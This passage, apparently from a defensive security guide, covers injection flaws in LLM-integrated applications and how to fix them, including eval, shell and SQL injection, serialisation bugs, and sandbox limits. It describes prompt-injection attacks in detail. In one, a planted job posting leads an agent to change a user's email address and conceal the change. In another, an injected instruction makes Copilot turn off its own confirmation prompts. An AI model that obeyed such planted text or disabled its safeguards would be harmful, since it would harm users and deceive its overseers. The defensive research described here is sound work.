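The reliable place for an allowlist is the host program's code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model not supply web addresses. In TicketOracle, the model would name an event, and the program would look up that event in its own list and then build the address. A planted review could still make the assistant search for the wrong concert, but could not make it request the administrative service.

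Some tools must accept arbitrary addresses, for example to summarise a page the user chose. Developers then often use a blocklist of internal addresses, which is harder to get right. In March 2026, CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) reported several flaws in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), one flaw was that CrewAI's search tools did not properly validate web addresses, so they could fetch content from internal and cloud services.

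A check that CrewAI did have was also inadequate. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62240* (2026) describes a function that looked up the server behind a web address once, compared the result with a blocklist, and returned the original address unchanged. The program then fetched the page from that address, which gave an attacker two ways past the check. The attacker's server could pass the check and then redirect the program to an internal address, or the attacker could point the domain name to a different server between the check and the fetch, a technique called DNS rebinding. The flaw affected versions before 1.15.1. To prevent both attacks, the program has to connect to the same server it checked and repeat the check on every redirect.

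Network rules can provide a second barrier. If the machine allows outgoing connections only to a short list of destinations, a request to a bad address fails regardless of what the model or the program did with the address. The internal service should also require a login, because accepting only local connections no longer protects a privileged service when an agent on the same machine can both reach it and browse untrusted pages. Microsoft (2026) drew this lesson from a flaw it found in a development version of AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents.

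File paths need similar checks. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes a tool, markdownify-mcp, that converted web pages and local files to formatted plain text. It accepted any web address and any file path, so it could return any file its process had permission to read. A developer can prevent this by resolving the path to its full form and confirming it lies inside a permitted folder. Microsoft added such a check to its agent framework Semantic Kernel after finding CVE-2026-25592, a flaw that let a model's output determine where the host program saved a file.

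For records that belong to people, the check has to use the user's access rights. The shop's host program has a database password that gives access to every order, so the database will not block a request for order 4418. The host program has to limit the request to the customer's own orders, and it must take the customer's identity from the login session. If the model supplied the identity as another argument, an attacker could influence both the identity and the order number and make them match. A customer without an account needs some other proof, such as a code that the shop sent to the email address on the order.

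This remedy depends on how much the user is allowed to do. In TicketOracle's planted-review scenario, an ordinary user asked about the concert, so the administrative service would have refused the request if it had checked that user's rights. If an administrator had asked the same question, the service would have returned the list even with that check. Similarly, a hostile remark in a delivery record can do far more when shop staff open it than when a customer does, so an assistant built for staff needs narrower rights than the staff who use it.

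### CVE-2026-26030: a search term that ran as code

In May 2026, Microsoft published details of a flaw in Semantic Kernel that let a search term run as code. To demonstrate it, the company's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model produces a call to the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how similar they are to the request.

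The vulnerable code was in the filter that discards hotels. In outline, the framework did this:

```
filter_text = "lambda x: x.city == '" + city + "'"
matches = eval(filter_text)
```

Python's `eval()` runs a piece of text as code. For Paris, the text is `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, which works as intended. The word `lambda` begins a short function, which here takes a hotel and tests whether its city equals the given text.

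If the city is `Par' + 'is`, the filter becomes `lambda x: x.city == 'Par' + 'is'`. The first apostrophe in the value ends the text that the developers opened, so Python treats the plus sign as an instruction to join two pieces of text, and the user still gets hotels in Paris. Even without an attacker, a city name such as L'Aquila would make the filter fail, because the text after the apostrophe is not valid Python.

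The framework's developers had anticipated that someone might insert harmful code, so they added three protections. Before running the filter, the framework parsed it into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and rejected anything other than a single lambda expression, which excluded import statements and class definitions. It also searched the tree for names on a blocklist of dangerous operations. Finally, it ran the filter without Python's built-in functions, to limit what code that passed the first two checks could do.

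Microsoft's researchers got past all three defenses. Their code passed the structural check because it fitted inside one lambda expression, and it passed the blocklist because it reached dangerous operations through names that were not on the list. Removing the built-in functions had no effect, because Python code can get the type of even a simple value and from there reach the parts of the language that load modules and start programs. The blocklist check also examined only two kinds of node in the syntax tree, and Python has other ways to write the same access, though the researchers did not need them.

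A blocklist is complete only if its author has thought of every dangerous name and every way to reach it, which is close to impossible in a language as flexible as Python.

The researchers' prompt started the calculator program on the machine that ran the agent, but a real attacker could have started a different program. The attack worked only if the attacker could get text into the agent's prompt and the agent used the search tool with Semantic Kernel's in-memory data store in its default configuration. Microsoft demonstrated the attack with a local model and gave no success rate. The demonstration shows that the framework would run such an argument, but not how often a given model would produce one.

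The repair has four layers:

- An allowlist of node types permits only safe constructs such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and fixed values.
- An allowlist of functions restricts what the filter may call.
- A blocklist excludes the attributes that lead from a value to its type and onwards.
- A restriction on names permits only the lambda's own parameter, the *x* in the example.

The main change is to list what is allowed instead of what is dangerous. An operation that nobody thought about would previously have run, but is now refused. The blocklist remains as one of four layers.

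These layers stop a search term from starting a program, but they allow boolean logic and arithmetic. Unless other code handles the apostrophe, a term could still break out of its quotation marks and add a condition that makes the filter match every record. For a list of hotels this is a nuisance, but an application that used such a filter to keep customers' records separate would leak them.

The framework could avoid the problem entirely by not building code from text:

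```
def matches(hotel):
    return hotel.city == city
```

Here *city* is a variable, and Python compares its contents without running them as code. It treats `Par' + 'is` as a city name, which matches no hotels, and L'Aquila works despite its apostrophe.

MITRE's public record of the flaw, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) dates the fixed version, 1.39.4, to 10 February, nine days before the record appeared. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation on 20 February, only one day after the record appeared.

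A similar flaw appeared in Spring AI, a framework for Java. According to Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026), some of the framework's converters translated structured filters into a database's query language without properly escaping the values (marking special characters so that the database treats them as text). Input could therefore alter the query, although the filter had been safe until the framework turned it back into text.

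### CVE-2025-5277: an extra command

Command injection follows the same pattern in a system shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Snyk found an example in aws-mcp-server, which runs commands for Amazon's cloud services on behalf of an assistant. The tool is a community project, not an Amazon product (GCVE, 2025). It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools.

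The tool checked that a command began with "aws" and did not directly call certain critical services. But a shell runs whatever follows a semicolon as a separate command, so any command could pass the check if it came after a harmless "aws" command and a semicolon. Snyk confirmed this with a command that only prints the current user's name.

An outsider usually can't connect to such a tool, because it runs on the developer's machine. Snyk therefore put an instruction in a file in a code repository. When a developer referred to that file in the code editor Cursor and later asked for a list of cloud storage folders, the model added the second command to the end of the tool call. Cursor asked the developer to approve the call, but the beginning of the command looked right, and Snyk expects most people would approve it without thinking.

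Snyk reported the flaw on 8 April 2025, and the maintainer had fixed it completely by 10 April. GCVE lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected. A program can prevent this kind of injection by starting the intended tool directly, without a shell, and passing each argument as a separate item, so that a semicolon has no special meaning. The program still needs an allowlist of permitted operations, because a correctly formed command can delete a storage folder.

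### Keeping a value inside its slot

A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, works in two steps. The program first sends the database the query with a placeholder in each slot, and the database works out its structure. The program then sends the values. By that point the structure is fixed, so nothing in a value can add an instruction or a condition. With the ownership check included, the shop's lookup becomes:

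```
result = database.run(
    "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer = ?",
    [call.order_id, current_customer]
)
```

The placeholder for the order number keeps an expression such as "4417 + 1" from becoming code. The condition on the customer excludes order 4418. The host program sets *current_customer* from the login session, so the model's output cannot affect it.

The query needs both parameters and the ownership condition. Without the condition, it would return a stranger's order to anyone who supplied a valid order number. If the supplied value were pasted into the query text instead of passed as a parameter, it could contain SQL that cancels the ownership condition after it.

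Placeholders work only for values, not for column names or sort directions. To let a customer sort her orders, the host program can accept only the words "date" and "price" from the model and translate each into a fragment of SQL that a developer wrote. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also point out that prepared statements are not enough when the model writes the structure of the query, since there is then no fixed code to protect.

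A web page needs a comparable separation. In 2024, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on DeepSeek's chat site, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use as their example of cross-site scripting. The prompt contained a script encoded in Base64, which turns text into what looks like a random string of letters and digits. The model decoded the string as instructed, the site inserted the reply into its page as HTML, and the browser ran the script, which could read the user's login token. A filter that searched incoming messages for scripts would have missed this one, because the readable script first appeared in the model's output.

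The site should encode the reply when inserting it into the page, so that the browser shows the script as text instead of running it. The correct encoding depends on where the program uses the value, because a character that is harmless in a database query may be an instruction in a web page. The host program therefore has to protect the value at each place it uses it, even if the value passed an earlier check.

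## Output that is itself run as code

The shop's order lookup had a fixed query with one slot, but when a manager requests a sales report, the model writes every line of the Python program that computes it. The model's output goes to an *interpreter*, a program that reads code and carries it out.

Python is one such interpreter, and a database engine is another if the model writes the entire SQL query. A template engine, which turns a page template into a finished page, may evaluate expressions in the template. A web browser runs the scripts in a page it displays. The host program already treats everything the model writes as instructions, so an attacker who controls the output has no slot to break out of. With Python, the result can be *remote code execution*, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine.

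### Why sanitising fails

Sanitising a value means removing or neutralising the parts that an interpreter could treat as code. This works for a city name because it never has to be code. To produce a sales report, however, the model's output must be code that Python can run. If the host program escaped that output, Python would receive harmless text and the manager would get no report.

The host program would instead have to judge what the code does. Here are two reports in outline:

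```
# returns per product
for order in orders:
    if order.returned:
        count[order.product] += 1
show(count)

# customers and their addresses
for order in orders:
    show(order.customer, order.address)
```

Both loop over the same orders and display something. The second is a proper answer if the manager wants to mail a catalogue to every customer, but a data leak if a hostile remark in a delivery record led the model to write it. The code is the same either way, so inspecting it can't show whether it is a leak.

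Even a precise rule is hard to check. Suppose the shop forbids any report that deletes a file. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. A checker therefore has to refuse some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through.

Filtering the question doesn't work well either. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that an attack on a database through a model needs no SQL in the message, because the model translates plain language into SQL. A search for SQL commands would find nothing in a request to change somebody's phone number.

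### Templates and web pages

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "prompt-to-anything injection" for attacks in which a prompt leads to harmful output that another component then executes or interprets. The components it lists include template engines and browsers.

Suppose the shop uses a template engine to produce its emails. The engine replaces marked places in the template with values such as the customer's name. Many engines can also calculate inside those marks, and in some of them an expression can reach the programming language underneath. The danger depends on where the developers put the model's reply:

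```
unsafe:  render("Dear customer, " + reply)
safe:    render("Dear customer, [reply]", reply = reply)
```

The unsafe line makes the reply part of the template, so the engine evaluates any expression in the reply on the shop's server. In the safe line, the developers wrote the whole template, and the engine inserts the reply as a value. The shop loses no feature it needs by making this change, because it never needed the model to write a template.

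Browser output is harder to secure when the application needs the model to write a web page, such as a report with headings and a chart. Encoding the reply would protect the reader, but she would see the page's source code instead of the page. The site can instead allow only certain elements, such as headings and tables, and remove everything else, including scripts. Images need care too, because loading one sends a web request whose address can leak data. If the page needs scripts to work, the site can display it in an isolated frame that the browser treats as a different website, so the scripts can't read the reader's login token.

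### LangChain in 2023

Developers ran code written by models because the models of the time were poor at arithmetic, which Python does well. LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, offered ready-made components that had the model write code for a problem, ran the code and returned the result.

One of them, PALChain, answered word problems in this way. Others answered questions about a spreadsheet or a data table. CVE-2023-36095 covers the vulnerability in PALChain, and CVE-2023-39659 covers the one in three data-table components. Each has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Both vulnerabilities arose because LangChain passed the model's code to Python without checking it. Anyone who could type a question into an application built on these components could therefore ask for a different program to be run.

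LangChain's SQL component worked on the same principle. It sent the model a prompt with the structure of the database, the user's question, and labelled blanks for a query, a result and an answer. The model filled in the query, and LangChain stopped it there because it would otherwise have invented the result. LangChain then ran the query, added the real result to the prompt and called the model again for the answer.

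In August 2023, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues examined how an attacker could abuse this in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. In the attack, which they called *prompt-to-SQL injection*, a message or a stored text leads the model to write a harmful query, and the application runs it. Kucharavy and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that the user's text is already the command in such an application, and Pedro and colleagues tested that idea.

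The researchers built a job-listings site with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 at temperature 0. The chatbot's database connection could read and write every table. They tested both LangChain's *SQL chain*, which runs one query per question, and its *SQL agent*, which can run several in a loop. They ran each attack 30 times.

| Attack | Instructions in the prompt | Route | SQL chain | SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
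| Delete a table | LangChain's default | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | LangChain's default | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read a whole table | LangChain's default | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table | Restricted | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data | Restricted | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Falsify an answer to another user | Restricted | Planted job posting | 100% | 60% |
| Change a user's email address | Restricted | Planted job posting | not possible | 100% |

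With the default prompt, the chatbot ran whatever anyone asked for. The researchers then added an instruction that allowed only queries that read data. A simple request to ignore that instruction failed, but a message that included a fake record of the same request already succeeding bypassed the restriction every time.

A second instruction told the model to return only the current user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record belonging to both users at once, which returned nothing. The protection failed when the attacker claimed to be user 2.

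Each run repeated the same text at temperature 0, so these percentages show that the attacks were reproducible, not that 30 different attacks worked.

### An attack planted in a database record

In the last two attacks in the table, the attacker never uses the chatbot. He posts a job on the site and puts instructions for the model in the job description. When an innocent user asks the chatbot to describe the available jobs, the chatbot runs an ordinary query, and the instructions enter the prompt with the other results.

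In the simpler version, the text contains an instruction for the model to answer that there are no jobs. The SQL query is harmless, so no check on the SQL would catch the attack.

The version that changes an email address needs the agent's loop. The SQL chain is immune only because it stops after one query. The planted text imitates the agent's working notes, so it looks as if the agent has finished the first question and received a new request to replace a certain user's email address with the attacker's. It also includes an instruction to answer the original question afterwards and leave out the posting that contains the planted text. In the recorded run, the agent read the postings, changed the address, read the postings again and gave the user a normal-looking list. The attacker could then use the new address to take over the account.

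Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks with six other models, often after rewriting the prompts. The change-of-address attack worked fully on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also changed the address, but then revealed the attack in the answer or kept repeating the change. GPT-4 resisted this attack but not the others. Guanaco and Tulu couldn't run the agent reliably enough to be tested.

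Newer models resist injection better, but the database connection's permissions matter more than the model. If the connection can write to every table, one successful injection against any model can change any record.

### LLMSmith: searching backwards from the dangerous function

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for the Python version of the problem across many frameworks. Their tool, LLMSmith, reads source code without running it. It starts with a function that executes code, such as Python's `eval()`, and finds the files that mention that function. It identifies the functions in those files that call it, then repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. This produces a chain of calls from a public function to the one that executes code.

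LLMSmith works backwards from the dangerous function and ignores files that can't lead to it, which keeps the search small. It took under a minute for eleven frameworks. PyCG, a general tool that maps the calls in a whole project, produced no result for LangChain in over 24 hours. But LLMSmith doesn't track which values are passed along a path, so the researchers had to check by hand whether an attacker could control the code run at the end of it.

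The researchers found 51 paths, 44 of which allowed arbitrary code to run. From these they identified 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The researchers received credit for 13 CVE identifiers, and the paper also lists a fourteenth, for a LangChain flaw that someone else had reported first. An attacker can trigger 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities through a prompt. The other three start from an uploaded file or a direct request to the framework, so they don't require a model to produce harmful output.

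The researchers next tested 51 public applications. They first checked whether each one ran code at all, since a model can make up a plausible result. To do this, they asked for things that a model can't work out without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length value calculated from it). Twenty applications passed this check.

Liu, Deng and colleagues ran their own commands on 16 applications and injected SQL into one more. Seven of the 16 needed no special technique, seven required a prompt that got round the model's instructions or training, and two required code that got round a restriction in the program. The researchers could open a remote command line on 14 of the 16 and gain full administrator rights on four.

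These figures don't show how common the problem was, because the researchers looked for applications likely to have it. They had source code for 24 of the 51, and chose those because the code called a vulnerable function. Attacks worked on 14 of the 24 (58%), compared with three of the 27 closed-source applications (11%). The failures are not much evidence of good defences either. Thirteen of the applications didn't work, ten did not run code, and the researchers could attribute only two failures to a protection.

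### AgentFuzz: prompts aimed at a sink

Reading code produces many false alarms, because a path may exist that no attacker can use. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead attacks running agents. Its tool, AgentFuzz, is a *fuzzer*, a program that tries many inputs on another program and watches for a failure. Ordinary fuzzers change input at random, a few characters at a time. This rarely helps with an agent, because an agent calls a particular tool only when the meaning of the request requires it.

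AgentFuzz works in four steps:

- It finds the sinks in the agent's code and the chains of functions that lead to them. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes requests that should make the agent use them.
- It sends the requests and scores each one on how well its meaning fits the tool and how close the run came to the sink.
- It revises the best requests. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the request. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the way, AgentFuzz calculates a value that satisfies the condition and puts it into the request.
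- Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and checks whether it arrives there as code.

One flaw AgentFuzz found was in a document search tool, which ran part of the search text as Python if the text contained a certain keyword. A random test would have had to use both the right tool and the keyword by chance. AgentFuzz could take the keyword from the condition in the code.

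The researchers tested 20 open-source agents that offer a web service, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. All ran on GPT-4o. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them, including code, command, SQL and template injection. The official abstract reports 23 CVE identifiers, but a later passage of the paper reports 27. AgentFuzz took about two hours on average to find a vulnerability.

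Liu, Zhang and colleagues then replaced the harmless commands with hostile ones and confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34. Fourteen of these attacks needed an added prompt injection, because the model or its instructions would otherwise have blocked them, and five had to bypass restrictions on the code. The researchers noticed that developers often relied on the prompt for protection even where a check in code would have been suitable. The developers of Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for instance, told the model to reject risky requests, and AgentFuzz found a vulnerability in TaskWeaver too.

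The paper reports a recall of 97% for AgentFuzz, which found 34 of 35 known flaws. That figure is too high, because the list of known flaws consists almost entirely of ones AgentFuzz itself found. A better indication comes from the researchers' manual check of 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe. Outsiders could not control 78 of them, strict checks in code protected four, and one was vulnerable. The agents contained 828 sinks in total, so if the sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single vulnerable sink.

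In the missed case, the agent stored the attacker's text in one turn and ran it in the next. *AgentLens* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of AgentFuzz, which looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, not for weaknesses that connect along a path. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies fuzzing to workflows that use several tools.

### Treating every reply as tainted

TaintP2X, by He and colleagues, analyses source code as LLMSmith does, but starts from the model's reply instead of a public function. It marks the reply as tainted and traces it forwards to see whether it reaches one of 236 sink functions. It detects calls to 49 model providers' interfaces and to 48 other libraries that pass requests on to models. A language model then removes false alarms, such as replies to prompts written entirely by the developer and paths that include an adequate check.

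On a set of 35 known flaws, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. AgentFuzz found so few largely because, unlike a tool that only reads code, it needs a working copy of each application and often could not set one up automatically.

He and colleagues also used TaintP2X to scan 4,772 public code repositories. It reported 101 suspicious paths in 75 of them, or 1.6%. Of these paths, 74 led to the execution of code or commands and only one to a database query. At the time of the paper, developers had confirmed seven as vulnerabilities and fixed five. The other 94 were unconfirmed, and some may be false alarms.

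### Smaller languages

If no checker can judge every Python program, developers can have the model write in a language too limited to do harm. For arithmetic, the host program can accept numbers, brackets and the usual operators, and reject everything else. Bisheng, one of the agents in the AgentFuzz study, came close to this. It still called `eval()`, but first required the input to match a strict pattern that allowed only certain numeric values, and AgentFuzz could not get past it. Even with arithmetic, the host program needs to limit the size of the calculation, because a short expression with repeated powers can keep a processor busy for hours.

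Removing the dangerous parts from full Python has a much worse record. PandasAI, which answers questions about data tables, restricted the keywords and functions that generated code could use. Liu, Deng and colleagues bypassed these restrictions with ordinary Python features, much as Microsoft's researchers later did with CVE-2026-26030. After LlamaIndex, another framework, fixed a flaw they had reported, they bypassed the fix through a third-party library that the generated code could still use.

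For sales reports, the shop could define a small language in which the model chooses a measure (such as returns), a grouping (such as product) and a period. The host program would build the query from those three choices. It would no longer run the model's code, so the developers could secure each choice like any other slot. However, the manager could no longer ask questions the developers hadn't foreseen, and allowing such questions is usually the reason for letting the model write code.

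### Read-only roles and rewritten queries

If the model has to write SQL, the database can limit what the query does through a *role*, a named set of permissions. Pedro and colleagues recommend giving the chatbot its own connection with a read-only role, while the rest of the application keeps a connection that can write. The model may still write a command to delete a table, but the database will reject it. In their test, this stopped every attack that changed data, including the planted change of address.

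A read-only database role does not prevent unauthorised reading. A customer could still trick the chatbot into listing all the shop's orders. The researchers' database role could block access to an entire table but not just to other customers' rows, and the chatbot needs the orders table to answer questions about the customer's own orders.

Their remedy is for the host program to rewrite each query before running it. Suppose the model writes a query for every address in the orders table, and customer 5 is logged in. The host program puts a smaller table in place of the original:

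```
# written by the model
SELECT address FROM orders

# run by the database
SELECT address FROM (
    SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 5
) AS own_orders
```

Whatever query the model writes, the rewritten version can only find customer 5's orders, so the host program does not have to decide whether the original is hostile. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. But the protection fails if the rewriting code misses any of the ways SQL can refer to a table.

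Some databases can apply the same restriction themselves. PostgreSQL, the one used in the experiment, has *row-level security*, which attaches a condition to a table and applies it to every query. Developers then have to make sure the model's SQL can't change the setting that identifies the logged-in user.

Neither a read-only role nor a rewritten query stopped the job posting from falsifying an answer. To address this, the researchers had a second model check the query results for hostile instructions before the first model received them. This check added about 0.4 seconds to each question and caught both planted attacks. An injection can also work on the second model, so the researchers describe the check as a partial measure.

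These defences and a fourth measure, loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance, stopped all seven attacks on a modified bookshop application. The researchers designed the defences with those attacks in mind, and nobody tried to devise new attacks against them.

### What a sandbox limits

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what the code running in it can reach. It may be a container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the machine's files and network, or a separate machine. Developers should also limit the time and memory the code uses, to keep it from exhausting the system's resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) tested 20 widely used open-source agents and found 36 ways to exhaust their resources, spread over 16 of the agents.

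A sandbox suits generated code because nobody has to decide beforehand whether the code is safe. LLMSmith found two ways to execute code in the agent Auto-GPT but did not count them as vulnerabilities, because Auto-GPT ran the code in a container. A sandbox can also have flaws. An earlier one, CVE-2023-37273, let code escape Auto-GPT's container by overwriting the container's configuration file.

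The two applications with an identifiable protection in the LLMSmith study used Pyodide, which runs Python in the user's browser. An attacker who types a hostile request runs the code on his own computer, so the server is safe. With indirect injection, the hostile code runs in the victim's browser, so Liu, Deng and colleagues are too optimistic there in saying that this approach fundamentally resolves the vulnerability. Pyodide lets Python use the functions of the surrounding page, so developers still have to isolate it from the victim's session.

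A working sandbox limits reach, but it doesn't prevent misuse of what is already inside. As Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out, code in a container can still steal the key that the agent uses to call its model, or delete user data through a database connection that the agent holds. The shop's developers therefore have to decide what a sales report really needs:

| Placed in the sandbox | What hostile code can do with it | Safer arrangement |
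|---|---|---|
| The shop's database password | Read, change or delete any order | A copy of the sales figures that the report needs |
| The key for the model provider's service | Run up charges on the shop's account | Keep the key in the host program |
| An open network connection | Send the sales figures to an outsider | No network access |
| Application files shared by all users | Alter other people's answers or record what they type | A new sandbox for each report |

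The last row describes attacks that Liu, Deng and colleagues carried out on their own copy of a vulnerable application. In one experiment they changed its code so that it gave every user a false answer, and in another so that it saved the access keys users entered. Anyone who used the application normally after the attacker would have been a victim.

Removing customers' names and addresses from the copied figures prevents leaks better than any check on the code, because the report can't reveal details that aren't in its data. The report can still give the manager false totals, because the code determines which totals it shows.

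The result also has to leave the sandbox, and it then enters the next prompt, where hostile text in it could trigger a refund. The host program can reduce this risk by accepting only a table of product names and numbers and checking the names against the shop's catalogue.

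## Output that is stored and interpreted later

The shop's customer notes are vulnerable to *second-order injection*, in which an attacker gets hostile text into storage and a program interprets it later. The text the model writes is harmless until another component reads it as configuration, an object, an instruction or a dependency (a package of outside code that a program needs).

Suppose a customer falsely mentions in a chat in March that the shop's management has approved refunds on all her orders. The assistant answers her question about delivery and saves a short note: "Management approved refunds for this customer." In April she asks for a refund on a parcel that arrived safely, and the host program pastes the note into the prompt. The note now looks like one of the shop's own records, although its only source was the customer's claim.

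The host program could have marked the note as tainted in March, because the customer's message was in the prompt. But such a mark usually lasts only while the program is running. The database column stores the note's text but not its origin, so the note seems untainted when the program reads it in April.

Other programs also read the note. On the web page that staff use, a script in the note could run as it did on DeepSeek's site. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian list reports, tickets, comments and chat histories as other places where a script written by a model could be stored and run later. If an accountant exports the notes to a spreadsheet, a note that begins with an equals sign may run as a formula. A check when the note is saved can't cover all these programs, and the shop may add more later.

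### Serialisation

*Serialisation* turns an object in a running program into text, so that the program can save it or send it elsewhere. Deserialisation reads the text and rebuilds the object. The format needs some way to distinguish a saved object from ordinary data, and many formats reserve a key for this purpose. The shop might use one called `_object`:

```
ordinary data:  {"text": "parcel lost"}
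saved object:   {"_object": "Refund", "order": 4417, "amount": 60}
```

When the loading code finds the reserved key `_object`, it builds a refund object, which the rest of the program handles like any other refund. A customer who can choose the keys in the data she sends can include `_object`. The program stores her data and later loads it as a refund that the shop's code never created.

The saving code can prevent this by escaping the reserved key. Whenever ordinary data contains `_object`, the code wraps the data in a second marker that means "plain data inside". The loading code removes the wrapper and returns the contents without building anything.

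### CVE-2025-68664: metadata that returned as an object

LangChain reserves the key "lc" to mark its own objects in saved data. Its two saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, did not escape ordinary data that contained this key, so the loading functions treated such data as a genuine LangChain object. *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, dates the disclosure to 23 December 2025 and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

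An attacker did not need access to the saved data. In LangChain, a model's reply has fields for additional information, such as `response_metadata`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces LangChain's advisory, prompt injection can control these fields, and they were the most common route for an attack:

1. The attacker's text enters the prompt, and the model's reply carries a structure with the reserved key in one of these fields.
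2. LangChain serialises the reply in the course of ordinary work, such as streaming events or recording the chat history, and does not escape the key.
3. LangChain loads the data again and builds the object that the structure describes.

The application's developers may never have called a loading function themselves, because LangChain saved and loaded the data internally. Cyata (2025), the security firm whose researcher found the flaw, counts 12 vulnerable routes in the advisory.

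The main danger was the theft of access keys. One kind of LangChain object stands for a secret. When LangChain loaded such an object, by default it substituted the value of an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program. Developers often keep passwords and keys in these variables. If the loaded object then entered the chat history, the attacker might be able to read the key in a reply. Cyata also found a way to steal secrets without seeing any replies. One of the permitted classes makes a web request as soon as a program creates an object of that class, and the attacker could choose the address and attach a secret to the request.

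The loading functions built only classes from approved LangChain packages, which limited the damage. Cyata's researcher hoped to find remote code execution but found only part of a route to it. An attacker could create a template in the Jinja2 format, which can run Python, but the code would run only if the application later used the template. Neither Cyata nor the advisory reports how often models produce the necessary structure, so the severity score reflects the possible damage more than the likelihood of an attack.

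Cyata's researcher writes that the bug went undetected for two and a half years and describes it as missing code, which is harder to notice than faulty code. The code was missing from the saving functions, but a reviewer looking for this class of flaw naturally studies the loading functions, where the harm occurs.

Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 escape the reserved key. By default, they also load only an allowlist of classes, no longer read secrets from environment variables, and block Jinja2 templates. These stricter defaults are still needed with the escaping because an application may load data saved by an older version or another program. LangChain's JavaScript version also lacked this escaping, according to GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025).

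The repair was incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) records a related flaw, CVE-2026-44843, published in May 2026. Some older LangChain functions still loaded data with the broadest allowlist. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) also reports that a mistake in recognising secrets let some structures avoid the new escaping. An attacker who could send structured data to an affected application could have it turned into a chat message, even a system message, which LangChain could store in the conversation's history. The model might then receive the attacker's text in the place reserved for the developer's instructions.

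LangChain fixed this in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 and is retiring the older functions. Applications that reduced each request to plain text before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed. The shop could do the same with its notes, since they only need to be text.

### CVE-2025-53773: an agent that could edit its own settings

A coding agent routinely writes files, and some of those files control the agent. GitHub Copilot's agent mode runs in the code editor VS Code, which normally asks the developer to confirm risky actions such as shell commands. In 2025, one of the settings that governed these confirmations was stored in a project file that the agent could edit without the developer's confirmation.

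In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Johann Rehberger describes how an attacker could use this. A hostile instruction in a source file or web page led the agent to change the setting, which turned off all confirmations. The agent then ran a command of the attacker's choice on the developer's machine without asking for approval. The edit added no program to the machine, and a check on that edit alone would have found only a valid line in a settings file.

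VS Code showed the developer each edit, with buttons to keep or undo it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent had already saved the edit to disk by then, so the "keep" button did nothing. VS Code also reloads some settings as soon as their file changes. A GitHub researcher used this behavior by changing the command that starts a helper program, and a calculator opened before he could review the edit.

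Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. Two other researchers had found it independently, which suggests that it was not hard to find. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA that lists no exploitation, but CISA made it on 13 August, when the public record was less than a day old.

VS Code stopped the agent from editing files outside the project and began to require confirmation before it edits sensitive files. The agent still saves ordinary edits immediately. VS Code's current documentation states that keeping an edit "is not approval before execution" and warns that file changes can trigger other tasks that watch the folder. VS Code's guide to its controls does not guarantee that confirmation will prevent changes made by commands and other tools, and modes that approve actions automatically can bypass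 confirmation.

Rehberger points out that developers often run several agents on one project. One agent could therefore rewrite another's settings, even if neither can change its own. The shop would have a similar problem if it kept its refund limit in a file the assistant could edit.

### Programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox restricts the agent's own process, but other programs may read the files the agent writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven ways past the restrictions on four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring such agents.

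The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* presents the findings as cases in which the agent writes a file and a trusted program outside later runs it. That is true of four of the seven:

| Product | What the agent wrote inside the project | What acted on it outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
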